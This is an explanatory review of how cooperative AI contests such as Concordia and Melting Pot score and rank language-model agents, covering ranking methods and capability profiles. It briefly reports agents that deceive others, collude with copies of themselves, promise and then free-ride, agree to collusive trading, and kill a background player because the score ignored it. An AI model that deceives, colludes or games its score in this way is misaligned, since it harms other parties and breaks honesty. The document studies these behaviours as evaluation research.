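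An agent called Synthetic_tom relied on theory of mind, the ability to work out what others believe and want. It used the history of the game to infer the other players' goals, relationships and likely next moves, and to deduce payoffs it had not been told. MegaMind's designers assumed that no single strategy suits every interaction, so they gave it several "expert" personalities and had it pick one after reading what had happened so far. Another team's agent used a Python function to calculate a value for each action, and combined this with judgements about agreements and relationships.

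Some teams tailored their agents to the contest itself. Sherlock tried to detect whether it was playing with copies of itself or with strangers, and changed its strategy accordingly. Secret AIgent looked for its copies to cooperate with them. Cooperating with copies can raise an agent's score in resident mode without any skill at dealing with strangers, but Sherlock and Secret AIgent both finished below the organisers' baseline. Another team treated the contest as zero-sum, and its agent, peace_agent, tried to confuse other agents by repeating and altering their stated plans.

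The scaffolds differed in so many ways that the results cannot show which ideas worked. The team behind Synthetic_tom credited the agent's success to theory of mind, but Smith and colleagues report no scores for the same agent without it.

In *How Behavioral Structure Shapes Agent Strategy in Language-Based Economic Games*, Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2026) made a similar comparison in other games of bargaining, negotiation and persuasion. Their agents combined fixed rules with a much newer model, Claude Sonnet 5. Agents that could use a structured record of the situation and the opponent's behaviour so far scored higher than agents that could not, by 2.5 percentile points in bargaining, 1.9 in negotiation and 5.9 in persuasion. All three confidence intervals included zero, so chance could explain the differences. In persuasion, the estimate was positive only when the record could change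 the agent's actual message or purchase as well as its choice of strategy.

Programming skill may have mattered more in the contest than knowledge of game theory. In a survey that 20 teams answered, self-rated coding skill had a correlation of −0.81 with final rank, meaning that teams that rated their coding higher tended to finish closer to first place. The correlation for game theory was +0.20, so teams that rated themselves highly on it tended to do slightly worse. Fourteen of the 20 teams felt short of computing resources, although the Cooperative AI Foundation's *Concordia Contest* (March 2025) reports that contestants had received $33,000 in computing support. The survey was small and relied on self-ratings, but it suggests that some low scores reflected bugs and a lack of testing.

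### Scores on the held-out scenarios

Raw scores in different scenarios were not comparable, so Smith and colleagues converted them to a scale from 0 to 1:

normalised score = (raw score − minimum) / (maximum − minimum)

The minimum and maximum are the lowest and highest scores theoretically possible in that scenario. If these were −2 and 8, a raw score of 3 would become 0.5.

On this scale, the average agent scored 0.426. The standard error was 0.005, so chance variation between runs had little effect on the average. But agents could score quite differently in other scenarios, since their results varied greatly even among these 14. They did relatively poorly in most, averaged above 0.5 in several and came close to 0.9 in one. If the 14 scenario averages had a standard deviation of 0.2, and the scenarios were a random sample of all the situations of interest, the standard error would be 0.2/√14,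 or about 0.05, ten times the published figure.

It is also hard to say how good a score of 0.426 is. The seller who paid 1 coin for a melon worth 3 to the buyer can gain at most 2, by charging 3, and the buyer can gain at most 2, by paying 1. If each trader's scale runs from no gain to this maximum, their two scores average exactly 0.5 at any price between 1 and 3, so even two perfect bargainers who always reached a deal would average only 0.5. Scenarios with uncooperative partners may have a similar problem, since an agent cannot earn the rewards of cooperation if nobody else will cooperate. Human scores would have helped show how much of the scale was achievable, but Smith and colleagues did not have people play the scenarios.

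Smith and colleagues included a reference player, which they call the "rational agent" but do not define. The Cooperative AI Foundation counted 15 submissions that scored above its best baseline. Smith and colleagues then used a statistical model that accounted for differences in scenario difficulty, and found only five agents clearly better than the rational agent. The other 20 were either about as good or clearly worse. Most teams therefore gained little from two months of work on their scaffolds, at least in the held-out scenarios. This comparison is easier to interpret than the average score because the rational agent faced the same scenarios and the same theoretical limits.

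### Which skills lowered the scores

The organisers labelled each substrate with the skills they expected it to require. They chose these labels, called demand tags, before the contest began, so they could not fit them to the results.

| Demand tag | What it requires | Substrates |
|---|---|---|
| Persuasion | Convincing others through reasoned dialogue | All except Haggling |
| Negotiation | Getting the best outcome for oneself by talking to others | Haggling, State Formation |
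| Discouraging antisocial behaviour | Recognising and punishing uncooperative actions | Reality Show, Labor Collective Action |
| Convention following | Adopting shared norms that emerge during play | Reality Show |
| Coordination | Matching one's choices to those of others | Pub Coordination |
| Calculation | Working out payoffs | Reality Show, Haggling, Labor Collective Action |
| Hidden information | Deciding when others know things one does not, or the reverse | Pub Coordination |
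| Social networks | Dealing with a structure of relationships | Pub Coordination |

Smith and colleagues estimated the effect of each tag with a regression suited to scores between 0 and 1. In simplified form it is

log(*s* / (1 − *s*)) = *a* + *b*₁*t*₁ + *b*₂*t*₂ + …

Here *s* is the expected score, *a* sets the score when a scenario has no tags, and each *t* is 1 if the scenario has that tag and 0 if it does not. A negative *b* means the tag lowers scores. Each agent could have its own values of *b*, spread around an average for all agents. If *b* for persuasion were −0.6, the tag would lower an expected score of 0.50 to 0.35, but would lower a score of 0.90 only to 0.83.

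Each of the first five tags in the table lowered the average agent's expected score by between 10 and 20 percentage points. Smith and colleagues take this as a sign that the scenarios test the intended skills, since agents did worse when those skills were needed.

But the tags overlap with the substrates, so their individual effects are hard to interpret. Persuasion applies to every substrate except Haggling, so its estimated effect depends heavily on how Haggling compares with the other four. Haggling also has few players and a simple aim, and either could make it easier. Convention following appears only in Reality Show, where agents also have to recognise which small game they are playing. Unless the tags varied between scenarios on the same substrate, the regression could not separate the difficulty of following conventions from anything else that makes Reality Show hard. Testers could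 address this by building pairs of scenarios that differ in one demand, such as a strike in which a worker has to win over two doubters and the same strike with everyone already convinced.

Smith and colleagues write that some agents had moderate success in negotiation tasks but struggled with complex coordination that required persuasion and norm enforcement. Yet negotiation is one of the five tags that lowered scores. Both statements can be true, because the first describes how well some agents did and the second compares scenarios with and without the tag. Agents might have done fairly well in Haggling and badly in State Formation, which adds persuasion, influential villagers and promises to keep. The results therefore do not support the simple conclusion that agents had learned to negotiate but not to persuade.

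There is also no separate tag for promise-keeping, reciprocity or partner choice, though the organisers had set out to test all three. The conference abstract, NeurIPS's *The Concordia Contest*, lists them alongside negotiation, reputation, compromise and sanctioning. If an agent broke every promise it made in State Formation, this would count in the regression as trouble with negotiation or persuasion.

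### What went wrong during play

To find out how agents failed, Smith and colleagues gave the agents' code and game logs to a language model. It judged whether each agent had followed the strategy in its code, briefly described the agent's negotiating style, and rated the agent from 1 to 5 on ten traits, including fairness, empathy and consistency. Common failures included getting distracted from the task, making selfish decisions and losing track of goals. Smith and colleagues often attribute these failures to the limits of the underlying model.

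Participants also reported that their agents' dialogue often did not match their later actions. In a strike, for example, a worker might promise the organiser to stay out and then go to work the next morning, either because the agent forgot its promise or because it lied and planned to free-ride. Both cases get the same score but need different remedies. Testers could tell them apart by reading the agent's working memory just before it acted. A plan to strike would suggest that the agent lost track of its plan, while a plan to let the others strike would suggest that it lied.

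A newer experiment, *A Push Down the Mountain* (2026), shows how much an agent's words can differ from its actions. A language-model agent acted for Deutsche Bank's trading desk while the rival bank UBS asked it to take part in collusive trading. The researchers added some of the desk's real past replies to the agent's history as though it had written them. With replies up to January 2011, the agent agreed in words 39% of the time, compared with 15% without them. It took part 17% of the time, compared with 12%, and participation showed no clear trend as the researchers added more replies. A tester who read only the conversation would have concluded that the agent had become much more willing to collude.

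The descriptions of negotiating style have a similar weakness. In one haggling game, a character named Ivy Mossheart failed to reach a deal, but the language model still credited her with "strong interpersonal skills and cooperative intent". It described Maeve as adaptable and patient for lowering her price, without taking into account whether she made money. Smith and colleagues found that agents with better trait ratings also earned higher returns. This does not prove that fairness or empathy caused the success, because a rater that can see how a game ended may give successful players better ratings.

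Some failures had little to do with cooperation. Smith and colleagues acknowledge that language models sometimes produced no meaningful output, which limited what the researchers could learn. When they normalised the scores, they replaced any score of minus infinity with the lowest score possible in that scenario. An agent that averaged 0.47 over nine runs would drop to 0.42 if a tenth run broke down and scored 0. Publishing the number of broken runs, and the average without them, would show how much of the low score came from poor social skill.

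### Did the agents fail to generalise?

The only evidence of a generalisation gap is that participants reported higher scores during development; low scores alone do not show one. Smith and colleagues present these reports as a limitation and did not publish a measurement of the gap.

They write that the reported drop may come from overfitting to particular scenarios rather than from a fundamental limit on how well current language models cooperate. Overfitting here means the designers tuned their scaffolds to the details of the public scenarios. For example, a team might have noticed that the boss in one strike always gave in on the third day, and so told its agent to hold out until then. That instruction would be useless or harmful in another town with another boss.

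If this explanation is right, the agents did fail to generalise, since an agent includes its scaffold. But the failure would come from the tuning, and the same model might do better with a scaffold whose designers had practised on more varied games. It would not follow that language models cannot generalise socially.

Participants could also have seen their scores drop without any overfitting. Suppose a team's agent has a true average of 0.45 on the public scenarios, and its daily scores vary randomly with a standard deviation of 0.05. If the team submits 30 equally good versions, its best daily score will be about 0.55 on average. A single score of 0.45 in the final evaluation would then look like a drop of 0.10, although the agent's true average had not changed. With 878 submission attempts, this effect could easily have occurred, and participants described the leaderboard as so volatile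 that several teams began to aim for consistency instead of occasional high scores.

Some of the final scenarios had uncooperative partners, and the evaluation model changed partway through the contest. Both could also have lowered scores without any loss of skill.

A real drop in performance on the held-out scenarios, of any size, would still be worrying, because they were only variations on the five substrates that the teams had practised on. A person who had learned to bargain over fruit in one town would expect to be able to do it in the next.

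The organisers released the scenarios, the evaluation scripts and the submitted agents, so other researchers could still measure the gap. They would need to run the 25 final agents and the rational agent many times on both the public and the held-out scenarios, using the same version of the model.

### A result about a small 2024 model

Smith and colleagues reported results only for Gemma 2 9B because they had limited computing resources. All the scores, tag effects and failures come from scaffolds around a small 2024 model, so they cannot be taken to describe current agents. Nobody appears to have published a rerun of the 14 scenarios with a newer model.

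A stronger model might keep better track of its goals, which would remove some of the failures in the logs. It might also change which scaffolds work best. Synthetic_tom prompts the model to infer beliefs, relationships and payoffs before it acts, and each wrong inference can spoil the decision. A weak model may therefore do better with a scaffold that requires fewer inferences. A strong model may benefit from the longer analysis, or may not need it because it makes the same inferences unprompted.

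Newer work does not fill the gap, because it uses different games. *MINDGAMES* (2026) reports on a contest at NeurIPS 2025 with 944 submitted agents from 76 teams. The agents played four games, including a three-player repeated Prisoner's Dilemma with conversation before each choice. One division allowed models of any size. The best agents again depended on explicit scaffolding, and many agents had trouble following the rules. These failures distorted the rankings in Secret Mafia, a game of hidden roles and deception, because agents could gain as much from surviving their opponents' errors as from playing well. *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation* compares models from several companies and generations, but it uses small games with fixed payoffs, such as the Stag Hunt.

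Anyone who reruns the Concordia scenarios will have to decide which parts of the simulation to upgrade. Smith and colleagues list access to Gemma 2 9B as the only computing requirement for reproducing their experiments, which suggests that the same small model also played the background characters and the game master. If so, some low scores may have come from background characters that could not follow a good argument or a game master that misjudged what had happened. For example, an agent can make an excellent case for a strike and still fail because the worker it is talking to loses track of the conversation.

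Replacing every copy of Gemma with a new model at once would probably raise the scores, but it would not show whether the agents had become better at cooperating or just had better partners and a more reliable game master. A more informative rerun would first give the new model only to the focal agents, then upgrade the game master and the background players one at a time. The old agents should also play in the upgraded setting, since any improvement in their scores would show how much the original partners and game master had held them back.

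## From game scores to rankings and ability profiles

A contest's scores record what happened in particular games, but people usually want to know something more general, such as which agent cooperates best or whether an agent is good at persuasion. Researchers use rating systems and voting rules to turn scores into rankings, and statistical models to estimate abilities from scores. Each method rests on different assumptions, and the Concordia Contest's ranking changes considerably depending on the method.

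### Elo ratings

Smith and colleagues ranked the agents mainly by Elo, a rating system designed for chess. The difference between two players' ratings gives the chance that one beats the other:

P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + 10^(−*d*/400))

Here *d* is A's rating minus B's. On the held-out scenarios, MegaMind, the agent that chose among several "expert" personalities, came first with a rating of 1588. The organisers' rational agent had a rating of 1477. The difference is 111, so the formula gives MegaMind a chance of 1/(1 + 0.528), or about 65%, against the rational agent.

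After each match, a player's new Elo rating is the old one plus *K*(*S* − *E*), where *S* is the result (1 for a win, 0.5 for a draw, 0 for a loss), *E* is the chance of winning that the formula predicted before the match, and *K* sets how much one match can change the rating. *Self-evolving expertise in complex non-verifiable subject domains* (2025) uses *K* = 32. With that value, MegaMind would gain 11 points by beating the rational agent and lose 21 by losing to it.

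Many researchers instead fit all the results at once with the Bradley–Terry model, so the order of the matches has no effect. Each player has a strength γ, and A beats B with probability γ(A)/(γ(A) + γ(B)). Elo expresses the same idea on a logarithmic scale. MegaMind's 111-point lead makes it 1.89 times as strong as the rational agent, which again gives it a 1.89/2.89, or 65%, probability of winning.

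On the held-out scenarios, the submitted agents played with the organisers' background characters, not with each other, so a "win" there can only mean scoring higher than the other agent did in the same scenario. The 65% is therefore a forecast of how often MegaMind outscores the rational agent. It doesn't measure the margin, since a lead of 0.01 counts as much as a lead of 0.50.

The gaps between the agents were also small. MegaMind led the fifth-placed agent by 26 points, which means it had a 54% chance of outscoring it. Even against the last of the 26 agents, its chance was only 73%. Smith and colleagues acknowledge that Elo rankings can be unstable when agents are this close.

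### Loops and copies

A single rating per agent cannot describe every pattern of results. Suppose agent A always outscores B, B always outscores C, and C always outscores A, as in rock-paper-scissors. Each agent wins half of its comparisons, so Elo gives all three the same rating and predicts a 50% chance of either agent winning in each pairing, although each pairing always has the same winner.

*Who is a Better Player* (2025) had language models play each other at five board games and found many such loops in every game except chess.

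Another problem is that near-identical entrants distort Elo ratings. *Evaluating Agents using Social Choice Theory* (Lanctot, Larson and colleagues, 2023) gives an example in which A beats B 55% of the time, B beats C 52% of the time, and A beats C 90% of the time. If the pool contains ten copies of B, Elo gives A only about a 63% chance of beating C, because the many close matches with copies of B pull the ratings of A and C together. Contests are prone to this because entrants often start from the same example code.

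### Treating scenarios as voters

Lanctot and colleagues suggest treating each scenario as a voter that ranks the agents by their scores. Researchers can then combine the rankings with a voting rule, without deciding whether a score of 0.6 in a haggling game is worth as much as 0.6 in a strike. Suppose three agents play nine scenarios with these results.

| Number of scenarios | Highest score | Middle score | Lowest score |
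|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | A | B | C |
| 3 | B | C | A |
| 2 | C | A | B |

A outscores B in six scenarios and loses in three, a margin of 3. B outscores C by seven to two, a margin of 5. C outscores A by five to four, a margin of 1, so the agents form a loop. Elo would rate A and B equal, because each wins 10 of its 18 comparisons, and would put C below them.

Copeland's method gives an agent one point for each rival it outscores in most scenarios, and half a point for each tie. Here each of the three agents gets one point, so they rank equally.

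Ranked pairs goes through the results from the largest margin to the smallest, keeping each one unless it contradicts those already kept. It keeps "B above C" and then "A above B". It drops "C above A", which contradicts those two, so the final order is A, B, C.

Maximal lotteries gives each agent a probability, which comes from an imagined game. Two people each secretly pick an agent, and the one whose agent wins the pairing receives the margin from the other. Always picking A is a mistake, because an opponent who notices will pick C. The safe plan is to pick A with probability 5/9, C with probability 3/9 and B with probability 1/9. Against this plan, an opponent who picks A gains 3 × 1/9 from meeting B and loses 1 × 3/9 from meeting C, for an average of 0. The other two picks also average 0. C gets more weight than B, even though B usually outscores it, because C is the only agent that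 beats A. To rank all the agents, researchers set aside those with positive probabilities and repeat the calculation with the rest.

All three methods rank an agent first if it outscores each rival in most scenarios. Voting theorists call such an agent a Condorcet winner. Other rules, such as giving points for each place, can miss a Condorcet winner, but they ensure that an agent that wins on two separate sets of scenarios also wins on the combined set. This property is useful for comparing familiar and held-out games. No rule that always names a definite winner can guarantee both properties, but maximal lotteries has both because it gives each agent a probability instead.

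Some voting rules can also predict results better than Elo. Lanctot and colleagues tested several on 31,049 games of Diplomacy, a mixed-motive board game in which seven players make and break alliances. They ranked the human players using most of the games and used the rankings to predict the finishing order in the other 3,000, repeating this for 50 random splits. Copeland's method made the fewest errors, significantly fewer than Elo. The Borda count, which gives points for each place, did significantly worse than Elo.

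### The contest's rankings side by side

Smith and colleagues applied all three voting methods to the contest, and an experimental one that counts every run of a scenario as a separate vote instead of averaging the runs first. The table shows how the six agents in the final cross-play round had ranked on the held-out scenarios, and how they did against each other. An equals sign marks a tie.

| Agent | Held-out Elo (rank) | Copeland | Ranked pairs | Maximal lotteries | Separate runs | Cross-play Elo (rank) | Cross-play rank, all three voting methods |
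|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Taehun Cha's agent | 1564 (4) | 2= | 8 | 4 | 13 | 1561 (1) | 1 |
| fluffyagent | 1577 (2) | 4 | 3 | 5 | 1 | 1538 (2) | 2 |
| Hyeonggeun Yun's agent | 1562 (5) | 5 | 5 | 6 | 4= | 1533 (3) | 3 |
| super_agent | 1566 (3) | 6 | 1= | 2 | 4= | 1476 (4) | 5 |
| Rational agent | 1477 (16) | 14= | 14 | 15= | 16= | 1459 (5) | 6 |
| MegaMind | 1588 (1) | 1 | 1= | 1 | 2= | 1433 (6) | 4 |

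Cha's agent, the eventual winner, ranked between second and thirteenth on the held-out scenarios, depending on the ranking method. It came thirteenth when runs were counted separately, which suggests that its averages may have depended on a few very good runs. For example, an agent that scores 0.9, 0.3 and 0.3 has a better average than one that scores 0.4 three times, but it loses two of the three runs. Smith and colleagues write that the winner was never in the top five on these scenarios, but it was in the top five by Elo, Copeland and maximal lotteries.

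The maximal-lotteries scores suggest a loop near the top of the ranking. The three agents just below MegaMind scored 17.43, 17.31 and 17.25. The decimal parts of these scores are the agents' shares of one lottery, and they add up to 1, apart from rounding. None of the three was clearly better than both of the others.

The ranked-pairs column may contain an error. MegaMind's Copeland score of 25 means it beat all 25 other agents, so ranked pairs should have put it alone in first place. The published table instead has it tied with super_agent at 23. The 26 ranked-pairs scores also add up to 325, the number of pairs among 26 agents, as they would if each score counted pairwise wins. The column may therefore be a second Copeland count from slightly different data, so the winner's eighth place in it deserves little weight.

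### First with one set of partners, last with another

MegaMind had the highest Elo rating on the held-out scenarios but the lowest in cross-play, below even the rational agent. The two sets of ratings aren't directly comparable, because each averages 1500 within its own pool. The six finalists averaged 1556 on the held-out scenarios, so their ratings had to drop by an average of 56 points in cross-play simply because the pool was stronger. MegaMind dropped 155 points, while Cha's agent dropped 3. MegaMind's implied chance of beating Cha's agent fell from 53% on the held-out ratings to 32% on the cross-play ratings.

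The voting methods put MegaMind fourth in cross-play, ahead of super_agent and the rational agent. Copeland's method counts only who won each pairing, so an agent that narrowly beat the two weakest agents and lost heavily to the three strongest could come fourth by voting and last by Elo. MegaMind loses first place under both Elo and the voting methods, but it falls below the baseline only under Elo.

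Skill with the organisers' background characters thus poorly predicted skill with other competitive agents. The personalities that MegaMind chose may have suited the background characters better than they suited the finalists, but nobody has tested this explanation. The final round also had only six agents, and Smith and colleagues give no error bars for these ratings, so chance may explain some of the changes in ranking.

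Cha's agent also comes first when Smith and colleagues combine the results of both phases, which they take as a sign of robust cooperation. But the combined results include the cross-play games that Cha's agent won, so they are not independent evidence. The agreement between the voting methods in cross-play isn't independent evidence either, because they all used the same games.

### Wins and losses in games where both sides can gain

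Elo and Bradley–Terry ratings are based on wins and losses, which suits chess better than bargaining. Suppose two agents reach a deal worth 6 to one and 5 to the other, and both would have received nothing without it. If the larger payoff counts as a win, the second agent loses rating points for a deal that made it better off. Its rating would have been higher if it had refused the deal and drawn 0–0. Some Concordia participants complained that metrics such as Elo did not always match their intuitions about cooperation.

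Comparing agents that played the same role with the same partners avoids this problem, because neither agent's gain comes at the other's expense. Such comparisons were possible in the held-out scenarios but are harder in cross-play, where the agents being compared are also each other's partners.

Current leaderboards still rely on wins and losses. *Schedule, Rank, Profile* (Plomecka, Yan et al., 2026) describes a system from Google DeepMind and the competition platform Kaggle that rates language models across ten games. The system turns every episode into a win, draw or loss and fits one Bradley–Terry model to the results, giving each game equal total weight so that games with more episodes do not dominate. Every game except Bargaining is zero-sum in some form, so a model's overall rating depends mostly on how well it competes.

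Plomecka and colleagues supplement the rating with a profile of each model's skills. Fifteen AI researchers rated from 0 to 5 how much each game requires each of six abilities, including social reasoning and language. The system combines the researchers' ratings with each model's results in the separate games. Such a profile can show that a model plays chess well but bargains badly, which a single overall rating would hide.

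### A winner with rules written by hand

The 2023 Melting Pot contest, the predecessor of the Concordia Contest, illustrates how a high score can come from something other than cooperative skill. *Melting Pot Contest* (Trivedi, Khan and colleagues, 2024) reports that the contest, which used four Melting Pot games, attracted more than 600 participants. Twenty-three teams reached the final evaluation on 51 held-out scenarios, and eight beat the organisers' best baseline.

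The organisers wanted to advance reinforcement learning, but the winning team wrote its agents' rules by hand, with separate rules for each game. In Clean Up, the game about a polluted river, the agents lined up along a wall. After 35 time steps, the two closest to the water became cleaners and the others harvested. In a game about claiming territory, each agent began with a fixed sequence of turns and shots. The agents treated any neighbour that did not make the same moves as a stranger and tried to get it within firing range.

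The held-out scenarios had new partners but the same rules, so instructions written for those four games still worked. Trivedi and colleagues also say that the final scenarios may have been more similar to the practice ones than they had expected. The top two teams did very well in a few of the games and very badly in others, which can't be seen from the average score.

High-scoring teams often left their background partners with low returns. In one video, two copies of a submitted agent killed the only background player and then shared the territory peacefully. The score counted only the focal agents' returns, so the killing carried no penalty. Trivedi and colleagues concluded that they should have ranked teams on each game separately and used several measures of social welfare. A year later, the Concordia Contest again ranked agents by their own returns.

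### How a measurement layout works

A measurement layout is a statistical model that tries to infer what an agent is good at. It uses the agent's scores together with labels for what each scenario demands. Tešić, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond the high score*, applied one to the Melting Pot contest, with seven possible demands such as reciprocity, forgiveness and convention following. For each demand, the model calculates

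λ = (1 − δ)ρ + δθ

Here δ is 1 if the scenario has the demand and 0 if it doesn't. The agent's ability to meet the demand is θ, a number between 0 and 1. So λ equals θ when the demand is present and ρ, the agent's "base chance", when it is absent. The expected score is the product of all seven values of λ.

Suppose an agent has a base chance of 0.9, an ability of 0.5 for reciprocity and an ability of 0.6 for forgiveness. In a scenario with only these two of the seven demands, its expected score is 0.5 × 0.6 × 0.9⁵, or about 0.18. In a scenario with none of the demands, its expected score is 0.9⁷, or about 0.48.

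Researchers know the scores and the demands but not the abilities, so they use Bayes' rule to find which values of θ and ρ make the observed scores most plausible. If an agent usually scores well but does badly whenever reciprocity is required, its estimated ability for reciprocity is low.

The example also shows that the base chance, ρ, is easy to misread. Tešić and colleagues describe it as the probability of success when no demands are present, but their equations raise it to the seventh power in that case, so a base chance of 0.9 produces an expected score of only 0.48. Small differences in ρ therefore change the expected score a lot. Values of 0.84 and 0.74, close to those of the best and worst entries, give expected scores of about 0.30 and 0.12.

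An ability also has to be compared with the same agent's base chance. If the base chance is 0.84, even an ability of 0.8 means the demand slightly lowers the agent's expected score.

### Can one skill make up for another?

Multiplying the values assumes that one skill cannot make up for another. If an agent's abilities for two demands are 0.9 and 0.1, the product is 0.09, but the average is 0.5. *Using profiles of cognitive capability to assess AI suitability for workplace tasks* (2026), which applies measurement layouts to office work, calls the way demands combine "the central modelling choice".

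Multiplying abilities makes sense for some social situations. A village elder who negotiates an excellent treaty and then breaks it gains nothing from having negotiated well. It makes less sense for a strike, where a worker who is bad at calculating payoffs might still persuade enough colleagues to join. If one skill can make up for another, the model will overestimate an agent's weak skill when the agent succeeds at a task that requires it. Researchers could check this by fitting a version that averages the abilities and comparing how well the two versions predict new scores.

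### Which demands the model keeps

Trivedi and colleagues had labelled the Melting Pot scenarios with 16 demands. Tešić and colleagues kept only the demands that were associated with lower scores, reasoning that a real demand should make a scenario harder. Smith and colleagues did the same for Concordia.

This rule can leave out skills that agents have. If every agent were good at negotiating, or if negotiation appeared mostly in easy games, the negotiation label would be associated with higher scores and the researchers would drop it. The profile would then contain only demands that agents struggled with. The organisers of the Concordia Contest chose their labels before seeing any scores, so the scores couldn't influence that choice, but selecting which labels to keep afterwards partly removes this protection. Tešić and colleagues acknowledge that some of the discarded demands may reflect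 important abilities, and say they had too little data to include them.

Some labels were also impossible to tell apart because they appeared in exactly the same Melting Pot scenarios. Partner choice, time pressure and ostracism formed one such group, and teaching and sanctioning formed another. Tešić and colleagues kept one label from each group, so the ability they report as handling time pressure could equally be skill at choosing partners.

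### High scores where cooperation was not required

The profiles support the suspicion that the top Melting Pot entries did not win by cooperating. Higher-scoring entries had higher base chances, meaning they did particularly well when the seven demands were absent. Some lower-scoring entries were better at reciprocating and following conventions.

The best entry from the winning team had a base chance of 0.84 and a reciprocity ability of 0.42, so adding a demand for reciprocity to a scenario would halve the entry's expected score. An entry from a lower-ranked team had a base chance of 0.81 and a reciprocity ability of 0.82, so its expected score would hardly change.

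Tešić and colleagues conclude that leading teams may have specialised in scenarios where cooperation brought little advantage. The background players' low returns and the winner's hand-written rules are consistent with this. But a high base chance could also come from general competence, such as finding the shortest path to food. The organisers also designed all the scenarios to reward cooperation, so a scenario without any of the seven demands may still have required a kind of cooperation that the labels did not cover.

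### Persuasion in the Concordia profiles

Smith and colleagues built similar profiles for the Concordia agents. The top agents differed from the rational agent mainly in their ability to persuade, and the lowest-scoring agents were weak at discouraging antisocial behaviour.

Like the persuasion tag's effect on scores, this result is hard to separate from the difference between Haggling and the other four substrates. The model also included a label for each substrate, but the labels cannot separate the two if "requires persuasion" and "is not Haggling" apply to exactly the same scenarios. An agent could get a high persuasion score by doing well in the other four substrates for any reason.

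Smith and colleagues showed profiles only for agents whose scores the model could predict with an *R*² of at least 0.35. *R*² measures how much of the variation in scores a model accounts for, compared with always guessing the agent's average. A value of 0.35 means that the typical error is only about 19% smaller than with that guess. For some agents, every model they tried did worse than guessing the average. Leaving these agents out makes the remaining profiles more trustworthy, but agents whose results do not follow the labels may be the ones that behave unpredictably in new situations.

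### How well profiles predict

Measurement layouts predict better than a simple average but worse than models that are hard to interpret. Trivedi and colleagues compared the methods on eight Melting Pot entries. On a scale from 0 to 1, the typical error was about 0.23 when they used each entry's average as the prediction, 0.16 with a measurement layout and 0.11 with XGBoost, a machine-learning method that combines many decision trees. XGBoost also did better on the Concordia data, where the layouts were about as accurate as linear regression. Its advantage suggests that the demands interact in ways the layouts' simple formulas leave out.

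Good predictions on these tests do not show that a profile carries over to new games. Tešić and colleagues divided each entry's results into blocks of five episodes, usually 16 blocks for each of the 51 scenarios, and used 653 of the 816 blocks to fit the model. Since 653 is not a multiple of 16, blocks from the same scenario must have been in both the fitting and test data, so the model was predicting further results from scenarios it had already been fitted to.

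A stricter test would fit the profiles on four of the five Concordia substrates and predict scores on the fifth. The current labels would make this difficult. If Haggling were left out, every remaining scenario would be labelled as requiring persuasion, so the model could not separate skill at persuasion from general skill at the games.

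## How recent models behave across many games

The Concordia Contest's five substrates are too few to show whether an agent's behaviour in one kind of game predicts its behaviour in another. Two studies from 2026 use many more games. Felipe Affonso of Oklahoma State University had 25 models play 38 games in *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation*. *SOCIALGYM* (He, Zhou and Sap, 2026) had ten models play 22.

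To test whether behavior in one game predicts behavior in another, researchers need to compare models with each other, because a sensible player cooperates at different rates in the Stag Hunt and in Chicken. A model that cooperates more than others in the Prisoner's Dilemma might also do so when sharing a fishery. If so, a few games would reveal a general trait. If the order of the models changes from game to game, each result describes only one kind of situation.

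### Alike in coordination, far apart in cooperation

Affonso's games fell into eight categories, including cooperation, trust, bargaining and auctions. Most lasted ten rounds. Each round, the model received the rules in plain text, a record of all earlier rounds and a choice between options with neutral names such as "J" and "F". Sixteen mostly cheaper models played each other, copies of themselves and scripted strategies such as tit-for-tat, with five trials of each combination. Nine larger models played only against the scripts, with one trial of each. Altogether the players made 826,990 decisions.

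The models coordinated at similar rates. The two players' choices matched in 62% to 85% of rounds, with a coefficient of variation (the standard deviation divided by the mean) of 0.06, so a typical model differed from the average by about 6% of that average. The models varied more in strategic depth, the number of steps a player reasons about other players' reasoning, where the coefficient was 0.11.

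Cooperation rates ranged from 1.5% for OpenAI's GPT-5 Nano to 71.5% for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, and the published rates give a coefficient of about 0.5. Affonso describes the range as a 48-fold difference, but that ratio is so large partly because the lower rate is almost zero. It would be half as large if GPT-5 Nano had cooperated 3% of the time. The difference of 70 percentage points is also very large, and it is less sensitive to small changes in the lower rate.

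Affonso's models have similar coordination rates, but they may all be mediocre at coordinating. The average rate includes Matching Pennies, a game of pure conflict in which one player wants the choices to match and the other wants them to differ. Van Duijn and colleagues reviewed older experiments and concluded that language models coordinate poorly. For example, GPT-4 played a game in which both players want to match but each prefers a different option. It could predict that its partner would take turns, but it kept choosing its own favourite.

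Longer reasoning seems to affect strategic depth more than cooperation. Affonso compared three pairs of models, with one model in each pair reasoning at length before answering. The reasoning model scored higher on strategic depth in every pair. But Claude Haiku 4.5 cooperated 39.8% of the time without extended reasoning and 39.3% with it, and Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash cooperated 28.5% of the time without it and 26.5% with it. Cooperation rates differed by more than a few points only in the DeepSeek pair, which consists of two separately trained models. So the low cooperation rates were probably not just due to too little time to understand the game.

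### What goes into a cooperation rate

A model's cooperation rate depends partly on its partners, and Affonso's figures can be used to estimate roughly how much. Claude Opus 4.6 cooperated in every first round. After that, it cooperated 92.8% of the time when its partner had cooperated in the previous round and 4.5% when its partner had defected, which is close to tit-for-tat. Its partners had cooperated in 72% of those previous rounds, so it cooperated in about 0.72 × 92.8 + 0.28 × 4.5, or 68%, of rounds after the first. Including the first rounds gives the published overall rate of 71.5%. If its partners had defected half the time and it had responded in the same way, its overall rate would have been about 54%.

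In Affonso's comparison, the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5 cooperated about 30 percentage points less than Anthropic's larger models, and Affonso suggests that Anthropic's training makes more capable models more cooperative. But Haiku also played against other language models, and its partners had cooperated in only half of the preceding rounds. After the first round, Opus 4.6 cooperated 68% of the time and Haiku 37%. If Haiku had faced the same mix of partner moves as Opus and responded to each move as it usually did, it would have cooperated 51% of the time, so nearly half of the gap may come from the partners. This estimate may overstate their effect, because some partners defected in response to Haiku's own defections. GPT-5 Nano's cooperation rate would have been close to zero with almost any partners, because it cooperated only 2.1% of the time after a partner cooperated and 1.0% after a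 partner defected.

The rate is also an average over ten games, and the label "cooperation" fits some of them badly. In the harshest of the four versions of the Prisoner's Dilemma, a player who exploits a cooperator earns 7 and the cooperator earns 0, while two cooperators earn 3 each. Two players who took turns exploiting each other would average 3.5 each, more than they would earn from steady cooperation, so the game does not meet Leibo and colleagues' definition of a social dilemma. Another of the ten games involves a bar that is worth visiting only if fewer than 60% of the players go. Neither going nor staying home is clearly the cooperative choice.

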